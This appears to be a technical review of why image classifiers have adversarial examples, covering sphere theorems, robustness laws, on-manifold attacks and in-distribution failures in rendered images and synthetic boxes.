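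In high dimensions, two inner points are typically about 1.41 apart, but a pair that includes an outer point is typically at least 1.64 apart. The method links any two points less than 1.49 apart, so every inner point, including a new one, is linked to all the inner training points, and outer points have no links. The method computes features from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes these links, and a linear classifier can use those features to separate the spheres.

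An attacker who moves the new point by 0.0375, an eighth of the gap between the spheres, changes each distance by at most that much. For nearly every point, this is too little to create or break a link, so the features don't change. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The proof is useful only in more than 500 dimensions, because in 500 dimensions about 11% of inner pairs are farther apart than it allows. In 10,000 dimensions, with 1,000 training points on each sphere, there is about a 98% chance that every inner pair is close enough.

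Distances work here because the squared distance between an input x and a training point z is ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² − 2x·z, and the dot product is almost always close to zero. The distance therefore gives the length of x, which determines its label. A simpler rule based on the same fact already works at n = 500. It averages 1,000 inner training points and labels an input "inner" if it is within 1.15 of their mean. The points nearly cancel, so the mean is only about 0.03 from the common centre of the spheres. Every inner point is within 1.04 of the mean and every outer point is at least 1.26 away, so the rule makes no errors, even when an attacker can move inputs by 0.11.

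A thousand examples therefore contain enough information for a perfect and robust classifier, so the ReLU network's remaining errors must come from how the network and its training used the data. The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, though, because the averaging rule assumes a round boundary, while the network had to learn the shape.

### Repairing an accurate classifier

*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* starts from an accurate classifier f. It randomly cuts space into cells narrower than the gap between the classes, so no cell contains data from both. Every input in a cell gets the label that f gives to most of the data there. A cell gets the wrong label only if f is wrong on at least half of its data, so the error rate at most doubles. An attack on a correctly labelled point has to move it out of its cell, and a small step can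 do that only if the point is near the cell's edge.

On the spheres, if f has error rate δ, the repaired classifier fails under steps of size ε on at most a fraction 2δ + O(εn) of inputs. So for a fixed failure rate, the step size it can withstand shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The paper compares this with the best possible classifier whose error rate is at least δ, and concludes that for fixed rates the two are within a constant factor of each other. That conclusion relies on the approximation that expanding a cap by ε multiplies its probability by about (1 + ε)ⁿ, which greatly overstates the growth of caps of ordinary size. At n = 500, the approximation implies that a cap covering 1% of the sphere needs a step of 0.005 to grow to 10%, but it actually needs a step of 0.047. The best possible step shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the construction falls short of it by a factor that grows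 like √n.

The construction is also impractical in high dimensions. Covering a 500-dimensional sphere with cells less than 0.3 wide takes more than 10²⁶⁰ cells, and the version with a proof has to sample data from the cells to find the majority in each one.

### Training can settle on a fragile solution

A small example shows how training can miss a robust solution. It has m training points at right angles to one another, each of length √n, with arbitrary labels. Gradient descent on the logistic loss moves a linear classifier towards the one with the largest margin, whose boundary is √(n/m) from every training point. For n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, that distance is about 3.2, even though the points are 141 apart.

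A two-layer ReLU network can do much better with one hidden unit per training point. Each unit is active only when the input's dot product with that unit's training point is more than half the point's dot product with itself. An active unit pushes the output toward its point's label. Changing the network's label for a training point then takes a step of length at least √n/2, which is 50 in this example.

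Gradient descent may not find such a network. Gal Vardi, Spencer Frei and their co-authors proved that gradient methods on two-layer networks can converge to non-robust solutions even when robust ones exist. Their theorems assume that the training points, or clusters of points, are nearly at right angles. The theorems do not cover the sphere experiments, whose fifty million points in 500 dimensions do not meet that assumption.

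A ReLU network can classify every point on both 500-dimensional spheres correctly. A group of ReLU units can approximate the square of one coordinate with a chain of straight segments, and the sum of these approximations over all coordinates approximates the squared length of the input. With segments 0.07 wide, about 19,000 units in one hidden layer are enough.

More data removes the errors that Bachmann and colleagues traced to a small output bias. In their averaged version of the model, enough data removes these errors for any nonzero output bias.

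### Fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many parameters

An attacker has to move the input of an L-Lipschitz function by at least 2/L to change its output from 1 to −1, so a small L makes the function robust. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that a model with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data with a small L.

Their main assumption is that inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, satisfy

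P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−nt²/(2cL²))

for every bounded L-Lipschitz function f and every t ≥ 0, where E f is the average of f and c is a constant. They call this property isoperimetry. It is concentration of measure stated for functions instead of sets, and it means that a smooth function is almost constant over most of the data. Uniform data on a sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

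The theorem further assumes that the labels contain random noise and that the parameters are not extremely large. If a model then fits its training labels more closely than the noise level by a fixed margin, its Lipschitz constant is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of order

L ≳ √(mn/p)

Roughly m parameters can be enough to fit m labels, but fitting them with a constant L takes about mn.

The product mn comes from a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random signs, and fix one L-Lipschitz function. By isoperimetry, either the region where it equals 1 or the region where it equals −1 has probability at most about exp(−n/L²). For the function to fit all m labels, around half of the examples must fall in that region, so the chance of a fit is at most about exp(−mn/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit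 only if p is at least about mn/L². The bound is nearly the best possible, because a function with a separate smooth bump around each training point needs only m(n + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They describe the estimate as highly speculative, since it depends on a guess about the effective dimension of photographs.

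The law doesn't explain the errors on the concentric spheres. The inputs qualify as a mixture, but the labels have no noise, and a robust classifier needs only one parameter, the threshold of 1.15. Noisy labels contribute directly to the error set, because a continuous network that fits a wrong label also gives the wrong answer in a small region around that example.

### Extensions of the law in 2026

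A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced L with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They assume that every classifier in the family has a true error rate above some positive level. If a classifier's training error is well below the lowest true error rate in the family, its stability is at most of order √(p/(mn)) when p is at least m and n is large. With p close to m, this is of order 1/√n.

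They conclude that high stability requires about mn parameters. But for a single distribution with isoperimetry, concentration of measure limits the stability of any classifier that uses both labels often to order 1/√n, however many parameters it has. More parameters can make such a classifier much more stable only if the data form separate groups, and the paper mentions mixtures only in a footnote.

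Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. Wider networks were more stable, although the gains eventually levelled off. The CIFAR-10 networks in the main experiment reached only about 50% test accuracy, so the result may not carry over to good image classifiers.

Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, weakened the assumption about the inputs to log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of their density is concave. Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian and the Laplace distribution, whose heavier tails violate isoperimetry. The original bound still holds if Q, which is roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61m. For much larger models, the proven bound is smaller by a factor of order √(m/Q). Under this weaker bound, a constant L requires only about m√n parameters instead of mn,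 ignoring logarithms. Peter gives an example based on Laplace distributions where the weaker bound is accurate up to a constant, but only when Q is more than 2²⁸ times m.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. According to Peter, its bound for inputs in a bounded region is of order √(m/p), without the factor n. That factor, the law's most demanding feature, therefore depends on isoperimetry. Some half-spaces in CIFAR-10 expand very slowly, which suggests that the number of pixels greatly overstates the n that applies to photographs.

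A large network can also satisfy the law's requirement and still be fragile. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-authors on two simplified models of neural networks. The one in which only the last layer learns was not robust at any size, while the other became robust once it had about mn parameters.

### Networks with random weights

Adversarial examples can also exist before training begins. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) studies convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the input. Suppose each position has k channels, such as the colour values of a pixel, the first layer's weights are random, and every activation function is odd, so that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2 · exp(−τ²/32), some change of at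 most τ/√(k − 2) times the input's norm flips the sign of the network's output, provided the output is not exactly zero.

The proof treats a random network with a fixed input as a fixed network with a randomly rotated input. The two are equivalent because the first layer's weights are equally likely in every orientation. With odd activations, the output is positive for half of the rotations and negative for the other half. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then shows that nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. A similar theorem covers ReLU networks of any constant depth.

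For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, τ must be about 10.9. For a fully connected network with 27,648 inputs, which the theorem treats as one position with 27,648 channels, the change is about 6.6% of the input's norm. For a convolutional network that takes ordinary colour images, there are only 3 channels (k = 3), and the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

This theorem describes typical untrained networks from a family with random weights, unlike the theorems that cover every classifier. It uses the prediction-change definition because a random network has no task, and so no error set. It shows that an architecture can be fragile before training, but not whether training makes it less fragile.

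### Is robust learning too expensive to compute?

Even with enough data and a large enough network, finding a robust classifier might take too long. In 2018, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn described learning problems where computation is the main obstacle. But in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan found that for Gaussian inputs, robustness adds little to the computation needed.

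Some classification rules have a boundary that few inputs lie near: for every r, an input falls within distance r of it with probability at most Kr. One algorithm finds a classifier whose error rate is within a of the best such rule's, while keeping the probability that an input falls within r of its own boundary to O(Kr). The algorithm's running time is n raised to a power of about K²/a⁴, or K²/a² when Kr is no larger than about a. Up to logarithmic factors, the second exponent matches a known lower bound for a broad class of algorithms, even those that ignore robustness.

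For these inputs, the computationally hard part is learning an accurate classifier from labels that may be arbitrarily noisy. When the rule is a ball, K is a constant, but the running time is still roughly n¹⁰⁰ for a = 0.1. On the spheres, where the labels have no noise, averaging a thousand points is enough to learn an accurate classifier.

### Which answers can hold together?

The ReLU network's errors on the spheres could come from a lack of data or from the training method. The averaging rule is strong evidence against a lack of data, since it succeeds with a tiny fraction of the examples the network was given. For the two Gaussian classes, the evidence points to a lack of data instead, because the lower bound applies to every learning method.

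The amount of training data and the size of the network can both matter for the same network. If the labels are noisy, collecting more examples to become robust also increases the number of parameters needed to fit them smoothly, because that number grows with mn. Bubeck and Sellke note that one way to avoid this is to stop training before the network starts to fit the noise.

The explanations based on network size and training can also both be true. With enough parameters, a robust solution may exist, but gradient descent may still settle on a fragile one. None of these theorems covers a deep ReLU network trained on 50 million noise-free examples from the spheres, so the cause of its remaining errors is unproven.

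## Are ordinary adversarial images inside the data distribution?

Most attacks on image classifiers can change every pixel. The result is usually a photograph plus a faint, noise-like pattern that no camera would record. The sphere and generator theorems limit how far a typical input can be from an in-distribution error. The nearest unconstrained error is no farther away, but it can be much closer, and the theorems don't explain the difference.

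### Attacks along the data manifold and away from it

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduced FONTS, a dataset with a known data manifold, to measure whether an attack had moved an image off the manifold. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A known function draws each 28-by-28-pixel image from a letter, a font and six numbers that shift, shear, scale and rotate the letter. The manifold is the set of images this function can produce.

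They attacked small convolutional networks in two ways. The ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack could change each latent number by up to 0.3, and it generated a new image from the results. It never changed the letter, so the correct label stayed the same.

For each ordinary adversarial image, the researchers searched for the nearest point on the manifold with the same letter and font. That point was almost always close to the original image, so the attack had moved almost at right angles to the manifold. Ordinary attacks therefore leave the manifold, but they don't necessarily favour directions away from it. With the font and letter fixed, the manifold has only six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so even a random change would be almost perpendicular to it.

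Stutz and colleagues also give a reason to expect adversarial perturbations to be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. If a well-trained network's loss is nearly constant along the manifold, the gradient has almost no component in that direction, so an attack that follows the gradient moves almost straight off the manifold.

For real images, the researchers had to approximate the manifold. On EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST, they used a flat surface through each test image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and ordinary attacks again moved images almost at right angles to the surface. For on-manifold attacks on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the CelebA faces, they trained a separate generator for each class. These attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Most of the altered CelebA faces were unrealistic because the generators were too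 crude.

### Only one kind of attack follows test error

The researchers then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The ordinary attack's success rate barely changed, except in networks with adversarial training. A strong attack's success rate could stay near 100% even if robustness improved, but on CelebA the average size of the adversarial change led to the same conclusion.

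Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors. This fits the sphere results, where robustness on the manifold also depends on test error. But on-manifold robustness and test error can be very different, as they were for the quadratic network on the spheres.

They can also be close when the attacker's step is small. If the latent numbers are standard normal and the error rate is 1%, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees an error within a latent step of 0.3 for only about 2% of images.

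*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists these experiments among several that found adversarial examples off the manifold. It notes that they all used synthetic data or small datasets, so they are weaker evidence about large photographs.

### Errors beside a perfectly classified manifold

A classifier can label every input from the data distribution correctly and still be easy to attack. Suppose the first coordinate of every input is 1 or −1, depending on its class, and all the other coordinates are zero. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ makes no errors on these data, but changing x₂ by slightly more than 0.1 can flip its prediction. Gradient descent would never correct the weight of 10, because x₂ is zero in every training example, which makes the gradient for that weight zero.

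*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies this problem in terms of codimension, the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the data manifold. When the codimension is high, an attacker can leave the manifold in many directions. To resist steps of size ε, a classifier must be correct everywhere within ε of the manifold, and this region has as many dimensions as the input space.

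In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell apart two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, using 1,000 points from each. They placed the same circles in spaces with more and more dimensions, and the networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose.

In codimension 1, 88% of the adversarial changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% for random directions. This is good evidence that the attacks favoured directions off the manifold. In codimension 500, 93% were within 10 degrees, but so are nearly all random directions in such a space.

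Another experiment used two flat squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with 450 training points. Every point on the squares was within distance 1 of a training point. Adversarial training with steps of up to 1 trains a network on points in the balls of radius 1 around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a bound that implies these balls fill at most 0.7% of the region within distance 1 of the squares in 500 dimensions. Adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable to steps smaller than 1 and became easier to attack as the codimension rose.

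A nearest-neighbour classifier resisted every attack in this experiment. A move perpendicular to both squares and to the line between them adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so it cannot change which point is nearest. The method fails on 500-dimensional spheres, where training points are far apart, but here the training points cover the squares densely.

The sphere theorem and the others that assume an imperfect classifier cannot explain attacks on a network that classifies the whole manifold correctly.

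### Treating noise around an image as the distribution

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* applies the sphere argument to real images by changing the distribution. It takes a correctly classified image x₀ and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The distribution of these noisy copies is known, although the distribution of photographs is not. The paper assumes that the noise never changes the correct label.

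Suppose the error set E is a half-space whose boundary is a distance D from x₀. Only the noise perpendicular to that boundary determines whether a copy is an error. This part of the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions, and it causes an error when it exceeds D. If μ(E) is now the error rate among noisy copies, then

μ(E) = 1 − Φ(D/σ), so D = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))

For σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, D is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (n = 150,528). An error therefore lies about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy does.

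The researchers tested this relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error it found was close to the half-space prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The attack searched only up to a distance of 1, so it could not measure larger distances.

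The formula fit single images less closely. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to that label, and a targeted attack reached it at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The formula would predict that distance only if the network labelled about 38% of the noisy copies as an indri.

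### Noisy images and clean images

The result for the noisy copies themselves doesn't depend on the half-space assumption, because the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to an error set of any shape. It implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)). The measured distances were close to this limit in the five networks tested. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by reducing errors under noise.

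The inequality does not apply to the clean image, which is at the centre of the noise distribution, far from nearly all of the noisy copies. Suppose a network fails only on the 1% of copies with the longest noise. With σ = 0.1 and a 224-by-224 image, the nearest error is about 0.16 from a typical noisy copy but about 39 from the clean image. The half-space example has the same error rate under noise, so the distance from a clean image to the nearest error depends on the shape of the error set.

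The shape matters in practice. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes to each pixel better than an ordinary network, but it was less accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 (78.2% compared with 96.9%). The paper attributes this to a strongly nonlinear response, since the network appears to round its inputs towards black or white.

Concentration of measure therefore helps explain ordinary adversarial images, but only when applied to a distribution of noisy pictures that is very different from the training data. A network can have a low test error on photographs and a much higher one on noisy copies, and this calculation uses only the error on the noisy copies.

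### How much of the input space looks like a cat to a network?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from images of uniform random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in the class exceeded 90%.

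They measured how widely the samples were spread with the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along principal direction i. The ratio is n if the variance is equal in every direction, and 1 if all of it lies in one direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% test accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class, it was about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the network.

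A million images of pure uniform noise would give almost exactly the same ratio, so the figure of 3,060 suggests that the search barely had to alter the noise before the network was confident. Strictly, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any network with a continuous output, robust or not, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above 90%. Still, the samples show that the network confidently classifies as cats a vast range of images that people see as noise.

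### A toy formula for the distance to a class

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the perceptual manifold with a k-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point in the unit cube. For another random point in the cube, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is approximately

(n − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The difference between two independent uniform numbers has variance 1/6, so the n − k directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute (n − k)/6. Within the ellipsoid's own k dimensions, the point is typically √(k/6) from the centre, and the formula subtracts R as if the ellipsoid were a ball.

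With n = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid. It is about 50 for the paper's example of a full-dimensional ellipsoid, whose half-widths range from 6 to 30. The formula gives only about 11 for that example because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball, which ignores the narrow directions.

Even the smaller distances are large compared with those in real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a norm of about 7, whereas changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255 gives a norm of 1.7. The toy model therefore explains why distance falls as dimension rises, but not why real errors are so close.

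It also assumes a random starting point, and photographs are nothing like random points in the cube. The researchers tested this assumption by starting their search for "truck" images from natural images of other classes. Across networks, the distances from natural images correlated strongly with the distances from random noise and were slightly smaller.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, as low as about 250, and their perceptual manifolds were farther from random noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few classes with especially low ratios produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer.

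These correlations don't establish the paper's claim that lower dimension is a prerequisite for robustness. A search that travels farther changes the starting noise more, which can lower the participation ratio, so the link between distance and dimension is partly a product of the method. Adversarial training could also increase robustness and reduce the ratio without either causing the other.

### How much of the vulnerability is in-distribution?

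Fawzi and colleagues found that the in-distribution robustness of their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks was 20 to 30 times their unconstrained robustness. But their factor-of-two theorem shows that a modified classifier can reduce this ratio to at most 2.

Most of the gap therefore comes from how ordinary networks respond to images the generator cannot produce. In principle, a defender could remove that part of the gap without reducing test error.

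Adversarial training has narrowed this gap, but even the best models remain vulnerable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench ranking. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The half-space estimate for CIFAR-10 allows a robust accuracy of about 94% at a similar error rate, so concentration of measure in the photographs does not explain the drop.

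In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report that Swin-L, a strong robust model, correctly classified 79.7% of a sample of 1,000 unaltered ImageNet images, and 62.3% under changes of up to 4/255. They also looked for errors that don't depend on pixel noise by searching the latent space of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, for pictures that two robust classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 pictures.

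Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of these choices. The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers in each pair gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one. However, the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. Most of the pictures therefore had a label that people agreed on, and one of the two robust classifiers got it wrong.

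Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that were not used in the search. Their choices matched people's 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Robustness to small pixel changes had not removed these errors. But the search gave the generator a blend of two class labels, and the pictures don't always look natural, so some may lie outside the distribution of real photographs.

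## Have in-distribution failures been found in object recognition?

The clearest cases come from computer-rendered images. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained object recognition networks on images drawn from a distribution they had defined. Small changes to the camera or the lights, within the same ranges as in training, often made the networks fail. The evidence for photographs is weaker because nobody can specify the distribution they come from.

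### Rendering images from a known distribution

Madan and colleagues took 3D models from ShapeNet, a public collection, with 40 in each of 11 categories. Ten numbers described the camera's position, the point it looked at, its upward direction and its field of view. Each scene had one to four lights, and eleven numbers described each light's position, target, size and colour. They drew all these settings at random from fixed uniform distributions and rendered 1,000 images of each model, about half a million in all. Every object had the same plain material and background, so neither gave a clue to the category.

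An image's correct label is the category of its 3D model, so moving the camera or the lights cannot change the label, just as moving a point along a sphere cannot change which sphere it is on. The new image is also in-distribution as long as the camera and light settings stay within the sampling ranges.

Madan and colleagues searched for errors with an evolutionary method they call CMA-Search. It starts with the settings of a correctly classified image and draws a batch of new settings from a normal distribution centred on them. It then renders an image from each one and runs the network on it. If the network misclassifies any of these images, the search stops. Otherwise, it shifts and reshapes the distribution for the next batch, using the settings that gave the correct category the lowest probability. If it finds no error, the search ends after 15 rounds. It doesn't need gradients, which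 the researchers found unreliable with so few settings to adjust.

### Results for seven networks

The table shows each network's error rate on random test images and the results of separate searches over camera and light settings. The attack rate is the share of correctly classified images from which the search reached an error. The shift is the average distance to that error, as a percentage of the settings' range. The last three networks are transformers and the others are convolutional.

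| Network | Test error | Camera attack rate | Camera shift | Light attack rate | Light shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 25% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 24% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 18% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 20% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 42% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 37% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
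| DeiT, distilled | 36% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

Each attack rate comes from ten sets of 20 starting images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are designed to keep their answers stable when an object moves within the frame. They resisted camera changes better than the ordinary ResNet18, but still failed in about half of the searches.

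The effect of a 1.83% camera shift on the image depends on the camera's distance from the object. Camera coordinates run from −8 to 8, so if the percentage refers to that range, the shift is about 0.3 units. At the average camera distance of 4.25, this is like moving four degrees around the object. At the minimum distance of 0.5, it could change the view a great deal.

On new 3D models from the same categories, the convolutional networks were five to eight percentage points less accurate and the transformers were about as accurate as before, so the networks had not simply memorised the models they were trained on. Madan and colleagues plotted the settings of the misclassified images and found no clear pattern, so the errors did not come from a few awkward viewpoints. People, by contrast, have particular trouble with upside-down objects and unusual viewpoints.

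They also tried the search on ImageNet photographs, replacing the renderer with a model that generates new views from a single picture. Slight camera movements caused errors in both a ResNet18 and CLIP. The researchers left out the blurry pictures that the view generator sometimes produced. They describe the remaining pictures as only approximately in-distribution, since they could not be sure that ImageNet's source would produce them.

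### Two boxes of random points

Madan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment to investigate the cause. They drew one class uniformly from a box with every coordinate between −10 and 10, and the other uniformly from a box with every coordinate between 20 and 40. They trained five-layer ReLU networks on these data in 20, 100 and 500 dimensions. Nearly all the networks they attacked were more than 99% accurate on random test points. They then searched for errors inside the box, starting from each of 1,000 correctly classified points and running for up to 1,500 rounds per point.

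The attack rate stayed close to 1 until the training set reached a critical size. That size was almost a hundred times larger in 100 dimensions than in 20, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million training points were not enough. As the training set grew, the errors moved farther from the starting points. Past the critical size, most lay outside the box and so no longer counted.

Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions left the attack rate at 1.0. The researchers expected this, because the errors come from the same box as the other training points and only make the training set slightly larger. Adversarial training usually generates new attacks throughout training, so this test does not show that the usual method would fail here.

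Some networks trained on large datasets were robust and others were not. To find out why, Madan and colleagues took a robust network trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions and varied one source of randomness at a time:

| What changed | Average attack rate |
|---|---|
| The random numbers in the search | 0.14 |
| The random order of training | 0.22 |
| The training points | 0.08 |
| The network's initial weights | 0.99 |

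Robustness therefore depended on the initial weights. The training schedule may help explain this. The networks made 100 passes through the data in batches of up to 64,000 points, so a network with 100,000 training points received only 200 updates, and its final weights may still have depended heavily on the initial ones. A network with 10 million points received more than 15,000 updates. The critical dataset size could therefore partly reflect the number of updates needed.

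### Are most points close to a true class boundary?

Madan and colleagues compare two explanations for the errors in the boxes. In the first, the learned function has spikes that scatter errors over the whole range of inputs, and better regularization could smooth the spikes away. In the second, the function is smooth but changes from one class to the other in slightly the wrong place. Random training points almost never fall near the true boundary, so they cannot correct the mistake.

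The researchers favour the second explanation. They argue that in high dimensions most data lie close to the true class boundaries, so a slightly misplaced boundary puts errors near most inputs. They credit the idea to several theoretical papers, including those of Gilmer and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues shows that most pictures are close to a point where the correct label changes. But the sphere theorem of Gilmer and colleagues concerns how close inputs are to errors, and its two classes stay the same distance apart in every dimension.

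Their evidence is plots of the network's answers on flat slices through the data. Each slice has a region of correct answers, then an unbroken region of errors, and then points outside the class's box. The unbroken error regions are good evidence against spikes. But the outer edge in these plots is the edge of the box, and beyond it is empty space, far from the other class. In 500 dimensions, a typical point is only about 0.02 from the nearest face of its box, so being near an edge doesn't distinguish the errors from other points.

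The other class is much farther away. A classifier can separate the boxes perfectly by adding up the n coordinates and comparing the total with 15n. A typical point lies about 15√n from that boundary, which is 67 units in 20 dimensions and 335 in 500. The corner of each box nearest the other class is still 5√n from the boundary, or 112 units in 500 dimensions, so no in-distribution error can be closer to the boundary than that.

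A smooth boundary can still pass close to the data if it is badly tilted. Suppose a linear classifier in 500 dimensions adds 275 of the coordinates, subtracts the other 225 and compares the result with 750, halfway between the class averages. It misclassifies only about three random points in a billion, but a typical point is about 34 units from its boundary, a tenth of the distance to the boundary of a classifier that adds all 500 coordinates. The tilted boundary has no spikes, and the classifier's errors aren't caused by the two classes being close together.

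A classifier can avoid such errors on this data. Given one training example from each box, a classifier that assigns each point to the box of the nearer example gets every point in both boxes right, with a chance of failure below one in a million in 20 dimensions and far lower in 500. This works because even the corner of the first box that faces the second is typically about 11.5√n from the example in its own box and 20.8√n from the other one.

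The dependence on initial weights is also evidence against the boundary explanation. The true classes were the same for the network with an attack rate of 0.08 and the networks with a rate of 0.99, so the distance from the data to the true boundary can't explain the difference in attack rate.

Concentration of measure within each box could still contribute in high dimensions. By the cube inequality, at least half of the points in a box this size lie within about 18.6 units of any error set that covers 1% of it. That is close in 500 dimensions, where two random points in the box are typically 183 units apart, but it guarantees little in 20 dimensions, where they are typically 37 units apart. Madan and colleagues report successful attacks in as few as five dimensions, where the typical distance between points is about the same as this guaranteed distance.

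### Common errors are easy to reach

Madan and colleagues could not make similar plots for the rendered images because the boundary between two kinds of object is hard to define. They still conclude that the image results support the boundary explanation, but a simpler account fits those results at least as well.

The networks misclassified 18% to 42% of random test images. If errors this common are scattered, they can be close to most inputs in any number of dimensions, so high-dimensional geometry isn't needed to explain the attack rates. The misclassified settings show no pattern, which suggests that the errors are scattered, but the errors for each individual object might still form a few solid regions.

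This account predicts that networks with more errors will be easier to attack, and they were. Across the seven networks, the correlation between test error and attack rate was 0.95 for the camera and 0.90 for the lights. The four convolutional networks ranked in the same order by test error and by camera attack rate. The three transformers showed no such trend, since their camera attack rates were all about 85%. Networks with more errors also tended to fail after smaller shifts.

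The correlation comes from only seven networks of different designs, so something other than the error rate could explain part of it. These results still differ from the puzzle of the spheres, because errors on the rendered images are common as well as close.

### A task with a measurable class boundary

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested the boundary explanation more directly. Their dataset, Squiggles, contains 60-by-60-pixel drawings of random curves, and the task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A computer can compute the correct answer for any curve. In the version they studied most closely, 1,200 latent numbers determine each curve, and changing them gradually can turn a curve that crosses itself into one that does not. The two classes therefore meet at a true boundary within the data distribution, unlike the separate boxes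 and spheres.

A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million drawings classified 98.75% of test drawings correctly. To estimate each drawing's distance from the true boundary, the researchers searched for the smallest latent change that altered the correct label. They guided this search with a second network, trained on a different family of curves to make it less likely to share the first network's mistakes.

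About 53% of the misclassified drawings were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with only 6% of ordinary drawings. Errors on this task therefore cluster near the true boundary, as the boundary explanation predicts. Many of the misclassified curves are hard for a person to judge because the crossing is so small.

Kindermans and Staats then attacked the network by changing the latent numbers and recomputing the correct label each time. Every drawing they produced was on the data manifold. The most effective of these attacks, which limited the total change in the latent numbers to a norm of 0.075, lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. A pixel attack with a norm of 0.15, which is very hard to see, lowered accuracy to 12.86%.

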